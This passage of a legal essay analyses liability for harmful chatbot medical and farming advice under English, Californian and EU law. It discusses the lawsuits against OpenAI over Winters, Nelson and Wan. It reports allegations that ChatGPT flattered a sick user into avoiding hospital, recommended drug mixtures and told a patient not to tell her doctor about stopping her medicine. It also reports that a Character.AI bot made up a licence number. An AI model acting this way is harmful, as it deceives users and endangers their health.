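In 2021 the UK Supreme Court set out a general method for negligence claims in two cases about professional advice. One was *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, in which accountants had wrongly approved a lender's accounting method. When the mistake came to light, the lender had to get out of financial contracts at a cost of over £32 million. The accountants were liable for half, because the lender had been overambitious.

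The other case, the UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows* (2021), concerned a doctor who carelessly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and also has autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known she was a carrier, so the mistake led to the costs of both conditions. The doctor had to pay only for the haemophilia, because that was the risk the woman had asked about.

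To see how the method would work for a chatbot, suppose an English heart charity offers one for help with heart medicines. A 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, which prevents the blood clots that an irregular heartbeat can cause. She asks about some bruises, and the chatbot tells her to stop taking the tablets. She does, and she also stops going to the clinic for blood tests. Within three months she has a stroke. A mole on her arm, which the clinic's nurse would have noticed, turns out to be cancer. A court would ask six questions about the charity's liability.

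1. Does the law compensate this kind of harm? Yes, because a stroke and an untreated cancer are both physical injuries.
2. Which risks did the charity have to guard against? That depends on the purpose of the advice. She wanted to know whether to continue with warfarin, so the charity had to guard against the dangers of taking it or stopping it wrongly.
3. Did the charity take too little care? It probably did if it launched the chatbot without testing whether it told people to stop essential medicines.
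4. Would the harm have happened anyway? The cancer would have been found earlier, and the stroke needs a calculation.
5. Is the harm connected to the risk in question 2? The stroke is, but the cancer is not. If stopping warfarin had been safe, as the chatbot told her, she would still have missed the clinic and the nurse would still not have seen the mole.
6. Does anything else reduce the claim? The charity might point to a leaflet in the box that told her to ask a doctor before stopping, or to a day's delay in calling an ambulance.

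For the stroke, suppose that over three months 6 in 1,000 patients like her have one without warfarin and 2 in 1,000 have one with it. The chance that stopping the tablets caused her stroke is then

(6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 67%.

A civil court requires a probability above 50%, so on these invented figures she would win and recover her full loss. If warfarin prevented only two of the six strokes, the chance would be 33% and she would get nothing, because English courts do not award a third of the damages for a one-in-three chance in injury cases. Evidence about her own health could change the result either way. If a popular chatbot told thousands of patients to stop a drug with modest benefits, it could cause many strokes, yet under this rule perhaps none of those patients could prove that it had caused theirs.

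Lord Burrows agreed with the result in both cases, but he preferred a more conventional list of seven questions to the six.

In *Chatbots duty of care*, Wong expects the hardest question for chatbots to be which risks the provider had to guard against. He thinks the answer will depend heavily on how the provider describes the product. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may have to provide advice as good as a human secretary's. If only the company's terms and fixed warnings counted, a general disclaimer could reduce its duty to nothing. That would be odd, because a human who charged for detailed medical advice could not do the same. If everything the chatbot wrote counted, a user could create a duty by tricking it into acting as a doctor. Wong expects the courts to avoid both extremes.

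### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have decided very little about AI. As Wong notes, few people would think it worth suing a large company over one careless answer. The nearest thing to an official view is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026. Technology barristers wrote it after a public consultation. It is not law, but courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Whittaker served on the expert group that advised on this one.

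In English law an AI is not a person, so a claimant must show that a person or company made the false statement. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a business may be responsible if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf or suggests that its answers are true. A court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's own website this way. Someone who simply passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its accuracy, is probably not responsible for its errors. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf.

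A charity that puts its name on a farm chatbot and tells farmers that experts have vetted its library would find it hard to deny that the answers are its own. A general app like the one Wu used in Anhui is harder to classify, because its provider labels the answers as AI output that may be wrong. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that even such a provider may be making implied claims about how it developed and tested the tool.

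The claimant must also prove carelessness. A chatbot cannot be careless in law, and a company is not liable for its chatbot's mistakes in the way an employer is for an employee's. The taskforce therefore looks for carelessness in what people did when they designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. This approach is harder for claimants than the reasoning in Moffatt, because even a well-tested language model gives some wrong answers, and the best evidence of poor testing is in the provider's files.

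A&O Shearman reports that an NHS trust could be liable for harm from a faulty AI diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust could then ask the tool's developer to contribute to the compensation. A charity that offers a chatbot through an app probably owes no such duty, so a patient could be better protected if a hospital provided the same chatbot.

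Developers could owe users a duty too, most likely when they build a tool for one narrow purpose. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. That leaves considerable room for claims about health, since developers know that people ask chatbots about their symptoms. The taskforce also thinks an application developer that has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, because it seems to penalise developers for being careful. But a developer that doesn't fix known faults makes harm more likely, and will have a weak defence if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

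Causation can be difficult to prove because nobody can fully reconstruct why a model gave a particular answer. Judges can draw inferences against a provider that failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations with different questions or safeguards. A simulation is only convincing if it uses the version of the model that gave the advice, so a provider should record which version answered each question.

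Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that when several parties contribute to the same harm, and no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to show only that one party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage. This could help a patient harmed by the combined mistakes of a chatbot and a pharmacist.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that another route would avoid the hazards. The driver's own fault would reduce the damages. Most patients know far less about their medicines than that driver does about the road. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce considers non-commercial users less likely than commercial ones to be at fault in this way. Smallholders do not fit neatly into either group, because they may sell their crops but many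 are no more able to check advice than patients are.

Strict liability offers little help in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it when a defective product causes death, injury or damage to private property. But the Act covers goods, and Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to count. A patient might be able to claim under the Act if a talking pill dispenser gave the wrong advice, but probably not if an app gave the same advice. The Law Commission plans to review this, and new European rules already treat software as a product. Extending the Act to software would still not help most farmers, because a crop grown for sale is not private property.

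### What a disclaimer can exclude

The disclaimer in Hedley Byrne defeated the whole claim, but Parliament has since restricted what disclaimers can do.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The woman who stopped taking warfarin could therefore disregard a line saying that the charity accepted no responsibility. She would still have to prove negligence, and the court might have to decide whether a charity that gives free advice counts as a trader.

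For other losses, a disclaimer may work if it is fair or reasonable. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 sets the test for farmers and others who act in the course of business. The leading example is Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), in which a surveyor valued a modest house for a lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable. It considered, among other things, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and time. This factor would help a farmer with no extension officer within reach. But the surveyor was a professional doing paid work, and a charity with a free app has a better case for limiting its liability.

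Singapore has a similar test. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches* argues that courts there would probably reject a standard disclaimer for AI errors, because they have already signalled that relying on AI without checking its work is negligent. But they did so in cases about lawyers, who have special duties to the court, so the same may not apply to a bank or a shop.

Even where a notice cannot exclude liability, it can affect whether liability arises. A clear label saying that AI wrote the answer and nobody has reviewed it makes it less likely that the provider adopted the statement as its own. A warning beside the answer, telling users to ask a pharmacist before stopping any heart medicine, would also be some evidence of reasonable care. But providers cannot avoid the statutory limits just by rewording their disclaimers. The surveyor in Smith v Eric S Bush argued that his notice fell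 outside the 1977 Act because it prevented a duty from arising, and the House of Lords rejected this argument.

### Reliance by people who cannot check

It is unclear whether having no way to check an answer makes relying on it more reasonable. One argument that it does is that Moffatt could have checked with one click and still won, so it would be strange to treat a patient who lives hours from a doctor more harshly. A service that sets out to reach people because they have no doctor would also have a weak case for objecting that they did not ask one. Lord Morris's reasoning in Hedley Byrne also covers people who rely on an adviser's "ability to make careful inquiry", and a charity with a library and a staff of agronomists can inquire far more easily than a smallholder can.

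The opposing argument is that a source is no more reliable for being the only one available, so someone who cannot check its advice has no more reason to believe it. When a mistake could kill, being unable to check may be a reason to wait. The woman on warfarin could have kept taking her tablets until her next clinic visit. A general chatbot's developer also does not assume responsibility for a user merely because the user is isolated, and the developer may not know that they are.

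The opposing argument seems right that whether a provider owes a duty should depend on what the provider did and offered. But once a provider has invited isolated people to rely on its advice, a court should not reduce their damages for relying on it. Their isolation should also raise the standard of care. In Paris v Stepney Borough Council (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer had to take extra precautions for a mechanic it knew to be blind in one eye, because an accident could leave him completely blind. Similarly, a provider that knows its users cannot catch a wrong dose should test its dosing advice more thoroughly.

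On this reasoning, a charity that sets up a chatbot for remote villages is easier to sue than a company whose general app reaches the same villages by accident, even if the charity's advice is better. A court could reduce the difference by asking whether the company knew many users were asking for medical or farming advice they could not check. The company's usage data would probably show that it did.

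## The medical-advice lawsuits against OpenAI

Three lawsuits in San Francisco will test how much responsibility a developer has for the medical advice its general chatbot gives. Two concern deaths and one a near-fatal illness, all of which the claimants blame on ChatGPT. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the court has grouped the main case, Winters v. OpenAI, with other suits over ChatGPT. News reports on the three cases, the latest from the end of October 2026, mention no decision on whether any claim is sound. The accounts of the conversations are therefore allegations, and most come from the claimants' lawyers, who chose which messages to quote.

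### Scott Winters and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, fell ill in 2022. Several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms, according to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, which his lawyers filed in July 2026. In 2024 he was diagnosed with bacterial overgrowth in the gut and chronic prostatitis. That June he began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible.

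In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb. The chatbot listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test without telling him to see one. It asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. According to the complaint, which includes a graph of his use over time, reminders to see a professional disappeared as he came to rely on the chatbot.

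In early June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later another forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan full of religious language. It told him he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend, and that he would need 8 to 10 more episodes before his condition counted as serious. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

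On 13 July Winters developed massive blood clots in both lungs and nearly died. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had replied that this was very likely "not something dangerous". The hospital's doctors attributed the clots to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

According to the complaint, the doctors also said that a series of smaller clots could have caused the earlier dizziness, which complicates causation. If the first clots formed before ChatGPT advised Winters to rest, its main mistake was to explain away symptoms that a hospital might have investigated. Winters would then have to prove that better advice would have sent him to hospital and that doctors would have found the clots, although the emergency crew had seen nothing alarming. If the clots came from sitting still, he would have to prove that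 he would have moved more without the advice, when he was often too dizzy to cross a room.

OpenAI can argue that, given his history with doctors, he had lost faith in them and would have stayed at home anyway. But he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he didn't need medical care, which suggests that a different answer might have persuaded him to seek it.

### A student's overdose and an epilepsy death

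Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 in Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, which Tech Justice Law announced in *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. They allege that after OpenAI updated the model in 2024, it helped him choose drugs for the experience he wanted, and that it recommended a mixture on the day of the overdose.

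The complaint links the change to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written instructions for how its models should behave. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, the parents say the spec instructed the model to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use and to avoid sounding preachy. Such a rule can be useful because people who expect a lecture may stop asking which drug combinations are dangerous, but it would be no defense for recommending one.

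Bowen Wan, 31, was a machine-learning engineer at Amazon in Seattle and had epilepsy. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (WPXI, 2026), she had taken lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, for several years. When she learned that she was losing her job, she worried that her memory and speech problems would stop her finding another, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose.

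ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the medicine in about 25 days and later sped it up. When she had seizures and other symptoms, it allegedly told her they were part of recovery, and at one point it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. In the logs, she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly didn't. Someone who asks that often will get both kinds of answer and can act on the one she prefers, so tests that score a single reply are a poor guide to this kind of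 harm.

People with epilepsy can die suddenly even if they take their medicine. California also requires proof that something more likely than not caused a death so, as with the woman on warfarin, stopping the medicine would need to have more than doubled Wan's risk. Wan's seizures during the taper help her parents' case because uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor for such deaths.

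In a short public response, an OpenAI spokesperson called Nelson's death heartbreaking and told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI responded similarly in Winters' case, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The retirement weakens the case for a court order about the model but does not affect compensation for past harm.

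### Mushroom guides and aeronautical charts

American courts have usually refused to make publishers pay for wrong information. The leading case is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991 under California law. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when choosing wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost.

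The court held that strict product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check what its authors write. The court would not require a warning either, since the publisher could not know which warnings a book needed without checking the text. It feared that liability would discourage people from publishing useful information.

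The same court had treated aeronautical charts as products. In Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981), a plane crashed near Las Vegas, and the court accepted that the approach chart was defective because it drew two views of the descent at different scales. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the court held the chart's publisher strictly liable even though the mistake came from the government's landing procedure. The judges in the mushroom case said that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use one. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

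The distinction isn't very convincing, because pilots rely on a chart just as the mushroom hunters relied on the book's descriptions. A better reason for treating them differently may be that a chart answers one practical question precisely, and pilots are meant to act on it without second-guessing it. On that view, a general explanation of dysautonomia resembles the book, while a recovery plan based on one man's blood pressure readings is closer to the chart.

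OpenAI also differs from the publisher, Putnam, which was distributing someone else's text. OpenAI's own system writes the answers, and the company can test it before release. And the state court in San Francisco does not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

The closest modern ruling is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), in which a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a companion chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She was not prepared to call the output speech at that early stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output.

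Garcia therefore supports Winters's complaints about the app's memory and flattery much more than his complaint that the diagnosis was wrong. It is one trial judge's ruling, made before either side had presented evidence, and it does not bind a California court. ArentFox Schiff says Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

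The law professor Jane Bambauer argued for caution in 2023. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, she expects the duty of care to depend on the relationship between the user and the AI. If they are like strangers, courts will probably treat the output like books and social media posts, for which it is generally hard to claim over a careless mistake. A specialised medical system could come to look like a virtual physician, with a physician's duties. She suggests courts start by presuming that AI output is like search results or mass media.

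This presumption is valuable because a developer that had to pay for every wrong health answer might stop answering, and people without a doctor would lose the most. But it fits the chatbots of early 2023 better than the one Winters describes. He says he uploaded laboratory results and X-rays, and that the app stored details of his condition and offered him personal treatment plans for months. By Bambauer's reasoning, that relationship is very different from one between strangers.

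### Design, warnings and negligence

California law treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design contributed to the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This considerably helps a claimant who cannot see how the company built its product.

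Winters's lawyers say the app's defects are its human-like style, flattery, memory and prompts that keep the conversation going. They avoid the mushroom case by challenging how the app works instead of what it said, but this makes causation harder to prove. A blunt chatbot with no memory could also have mistaken the clots for a nerve problem, and Winters might have stayed in his recliner anyway. His best reply is that a less flattering system would have agreed with his church friends about the hospital. OpenAI had admitted that a spring 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, but it withdrew the update before his first dizzy spell.

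The complaint also argues that a safer design was available, because OpenAI already blocks requests for song lyrics and instructions for making poison. But recognising a request for lyrics is much easier than recognising when a dizzy spell is dangerous. At one point, the complaint also carelessly describes the defect as encouraging delusional and conspiratorial beliefs, which is not what Winters says happened to him. His lawyers can probably correct this.

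The failure-to-warn claim concerns the line telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Winters says the line was too small and too general, and that OpenAI should have warned about dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence. The claim's weakness is that people around him were urging him to see a doctor, and ChatGPT itself had recommended one in 2024. A jury may doubt that a better label would have persuaded him when these stronger warnings did not. He could answer that the app praised him for ignoring those people, so the warning needed to come from the app.

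California negligence law starts from the rule that everyone owes others ordinary care and then considers exceptions, which is a better starting point for claimants than English law offers. OpenAI could ask for an exception on the ground that its output is speech, or argue that it could not foresee the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is making the second argument in Florida, saying it could not have known what a gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The foreseeability argument is weaker against a man who described his own symptoms to the app for months.

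Winters also has to prove that OpenAI was careless. He alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into days so that GPT-4o would launch one day before a rival's model, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally took charge of the process. If the case proceeds, his lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records. They would still need to show that longer testing would have revealed this kind of failure, which appeared only gradually over a year of conversations. Under California law, any fault by Winters would reduce his damages but not defeat the claim.

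### Practising medicine without a licence

All three suits allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents base this claim on the tapering schedule. California forbids practising medicine without a certificate. If a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, to a person it is meant to protect, the court presumes that the defendant was negligent. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took reasonable care, so this argument could make negligence much easier for Winters to prove.

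One difficulty is deciding what counts as practising medicine. Writing a medical textbook requires no licence, and neither does running a website that lists the causes of dizziness. Winters has a good argument that ChatGPT did more, because it allegedly read his results, ruled out some diseases, named another and told him how to treat it. OpenAI can reply that the statute was meant for people who pose as doctors, and that a computer program is not a person. The claimants would answer that OpenAI itself is practising medicine through its software.

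Another difficulty is causation, because a licensed doctor can give the same bad advice as someone without a licence. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), New York's highest court held that the lack of a licence did not by itself show that a chiropractor had treated a patient carelessly. California's courts need not follow that case, but OpenAI will probably make the same argument.

The complaint also refers to an exemption for some unlicensed practitioners. They must disclose that they have no licence, and the exemption does not cover those who recommend stopping prescription drugs. That exclusion may matter most to Wan's parents, since a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure medicine comes very close to such a recommendation. OpenAI could say that Wan had already decided to stop and asked only how.

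A newer California law, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, bars AI systems from using words that imply their advice comes from a licensed human professional. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's clots. Courts don't normally apply a new law to earlier conduct, so it is a weak basis for compensation in either case. The timing is better for Wan's parents' case, because she died in February 2026 and at least part of the taper probably took place that year.

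The wording of section 4999.9 fits the complaint poorly, though. ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of Winters's history, the complaint's examples, don't amount to a claim to be a licensed human. The law fits Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI much better, because one of that company's chatbots allegedly made up a licence number, ArentFox Schiff reports. The section also does little about a chatbot that openly calls itself an AI and still gives dangerous medical advice.

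### What a single wrong answer would lack

A farmer or patient harmed by one wrong answer would find it hard to bring a similar lawsuit. Winters can quote hundreds of dated messages, and Wan's parents can count how often she asked for reassurance. A farmer who got the advice second-hand has no such log and may not know which service the advice came from. The provider may still have a log, but somebody has to ask for it before the provider deletes it.

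The long conversations are also central to the design claims. Flattery, memory and emotional dependence matter little when a chatbot gives a stranger the wrong dose once. That user would have to argue directly that the information was wrong, and that kind of claim failed in the mushroom case. The user's best answer would be to compare the chatbot to an aeronautical chart, because a dose for one product on one crop is also precise, practical and meant to be followed. In the Alaskan case, it was no excuse that the error came from an official source.

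The plaintiffs in the three suits also have a wealthy defendant they can sue. Winters lives in Florida and Wan lived in Seattle, but both cases are in San Francisco because OpenAI has its headquarters there. A Kenyan farmer could try to sue in the same court, but the judge might decline the case because the field and the witnesses are in Kenya. If the advice came from a local charity's service, the charity would be easier to sue, but it might have no savings or insurance.

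Then there is the cost of a lawyer. In American injury cases, lawyers often take about a third of the award and nothing if they lose. Suppose a case costs $200,000 to prepare and has a 30% chance of success. The expected fee is

0.30 × ⅓ × award = one tenth of the award,

so the award has to exceed $2 million before the case pays for itself. A death or a near-fatal illness can reach that. Wu's sesame in Anhui, worth perhaps $22,000, would bring an expected fee of $2,200, and most smallholders' losses are far smaller.

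Non-profit lawyers can take cases that don't pay. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* lists three organisations acting for Winters, including an institute at Temple University. A Yale clinic is helping Nelson's parents. But these groups can take only a few cases, and they have good reason to pick those with serious injuries and vivid evidence.

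Wan had a doctor, and Winters's wife is a registered nurse. Unlike an isolated user, both had someone better to ask, and OpenAI can use that against their claims.

The orders Winters wants would also affect patients with no clinic nearby. Besides damages, he wants the court to make OpenAI program ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment and to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. He also wants ChatGPT Health paused until outside auditors find it safe. To justify the pause, the complaint cites the disputed triage test of ChatGPT Health. Refusals might well have protected Winters, who could call an ambulance, but a parent with a feverish child four hours from a clinic would get no answer. Ending the conversation in an emergency would be dangerous unless the last message told the parent what to do. Damages would give OpenAI a reason to reduce errors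 while still allowing ChatGPT to answer that parent.

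## European product liability and wrong information

The European Union has a case similar to the American mushroom-guide case. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The columnist, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain.

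She sued the newspaper's publisher, Krone-Verlag. According to Mondaq, the first court dismissed her claim because it could not attribute negligence to the publisher. On appeal she turned to product liability, which does not require negligence. Austria's supreme court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether wrong advice can make a newspaper a defective product.

The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), explains that a product is defective because of its own characteristics, and the advice concerned horseradish, not the newspaper. The reader would have had a case if the ink had burned her hands. The advice was a service that the newspaper carried, and EU product liability does not cover services. The publisher, printer and columnist were therefore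 not strictly liable. National law could still allow a claim based on fault or contract, but the reader had already lost on fault.

### Software as a product

The court applied a 1985 directive that defined products as movable goods and electricity. Its replacement is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

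The new definition of a product includes software. In the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the recitals (introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles) list AI systems as software, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. A free chatbot also counts as a product if the company supplies it as part of a commercial activity, whereas the Hangzhou court treated a chatbot as a service. But the recitals also state that information is not a product, and give the content of e-books and media files as examples.

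The manufacturer of defective software is liable, and a company counts as the manufacturer if it developed the software or puts its own name on it. A chain of clinics that offers a chatbot under its own brand could therefore be liable, and so could the developer of a defective model inside the chatbot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

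The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial app is still liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether a charity's free farm app counts as commercial. The recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial, so an app may count as commercial even if it is free.

Software on the market before 9 December stays under the old rules until it is substantially modified. Broadly, a substantial modification is a change in the software's performance or purpose that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that adds to or alters the danger. Companies replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, and they may well argue that they foresaw each replacement.

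### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public can expect, how people will foreseeably use the product, and the specific needs of its intended users. Because users' needs count, an app for people who live far from a doctor should arguably meet a higher standard. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use.

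One wrong answer does not prove a defect, though. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (June 2026), written by a group of law professors, notes that the public cannot expect absolute safety and that some software errors seem unavoidable. If a health app gets one dosing question in 10,000 wrong, a national court will have to decide whether the public can expect better. It is also unsettled whether the court may weigh the app's benefits against its risks.

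The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier.

- **Disclosure.** Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form the claimant can understand. The court can protect trade secrets.
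- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Presumed causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the link.
- **Complex cases.** Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI works.

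The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may matter most in countries where courts demand a high degree of probability. There was a 67% chance that stopping her tablets caused the stroke of the woman on warfarin. That is enough to prove causation in England but might not be in such a country. Under the directive, it could be enough to make the link "likely".

### Which countries have adopted it

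A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing them is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, were at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

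Others may have finished since. Germany is probably ready, because Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told German readers on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria, where the horseradish case began, was not ready on 4 December, when Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

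People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a patient there would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Defective software or unprotected information?

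The directive does not settle whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in software or just information. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

The argument for treating a chatbot's answer as information starts with the recital that excludes information from product liability. Like the advice in the horseradish column, a wrong dose from a chatbot concerns something other than the product itself and causes harm only if someone follows it. The company could argue that its software worked properly because it was meant to produce a readable reply. Holding the company strictly liable would also seem arbitrary if a medical website could publish the same sentence without strict liability.

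The argument for calling a chatbot's wrong answer defective software is that the chatbot composes the answer when the user asks, whereas a newspaper prints what somebody has already written. The European Law Institute tentatively takes this view and illustrates it with three versions of the horseradish story set on a social media platform.

1. The platform's AI shows a post in which a person has typed eight hours instead of eight minutes. This is information, and the platform has the same protection as a newspaper.
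2. The AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gives eight hours. The software caused the injury, so the platform is liable.
3. Several posts give the correct time, but the AI has learned to show only the longest treatment and picks the wrong one. The software again caused the injury, this time by its selection.

The second argument seems stronger, because the recital on information mentions the content of digital files, and a newly generated answer fits that description poorly. But the directive's reference to AI systems does not prove the point, because the directive would still cover AI that drives a car or controls an insulin pump even if chatbot answers counted as information.

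Retrieval-augmented generation makes the distinction harder to apply. If a farm chatbot quotes a wrong dose word for word from an official manual, the case resembles the first version of the story. If it retrieves the passage for the wrong crop, the case resembles the third. If it accurately restates the manual's mistake in simpler words, the case falls between the first and the second. The problem is realistic, since inconsistent government documents caused some of ASHABot's errors. The user sees the same wrong dose in each case and usually cannot tell how it arose.

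A company could also argue that its chatbot is a service rather than a product. The institute suggests looking at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who types the input and who checks the output. A patient who opens a chatbot at home does all four, so for that patient the chatbot is a product. If a nurse uses it to answer patients, the health service is the user and its reply to the patient is a service. The health service could therefore avoid strict liability for that reply by having a nurse use the chatbot, although the tool's developer could still be liable for a defect.

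### A patient with the wrong dose

Suppose a company launches a health app in Hungary in 2027. A man with arthritis asks it how to take his methotrexate. People with arthritis take this drug once a week, but the app tells him to take his weekly dose every day. Nine days later he is in hospital with damaged bone marrow, and he loses €12,000 in earnings.

The claimant has a screenshot of the answer and asks the court to order the company to disclose its tests of the app on methotrexate questions. Confusing the drug's weekly and daily doses is a well-known danger, so the court could well find that the public is entitled to expect better from an app that answers dosing questions. If the company withholds the tests, the court will presume a defect. Bone marrow damage is a typical result of taking methotrexate daily, so he should also benefit from the presumption that the defect caused his injury.

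The company could try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak, because anyone could have asked the app about methotrexate before the launch. The man's own carelessness is a better argument. If the packet was clearly labelled "once a week", the court might reduce the damages by a quarter, to €9,000. It could not reduce them on the ground that a pharmacist had also missed the mistake.

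He could also claim his medical costs and, as far as Hungarian law allows, compensation for pain. But all of this depends on the court treating the answer as software. If the court treats it as information, he has to prove negligence, as the horseradish reader did.

### A farmer with a dead crop

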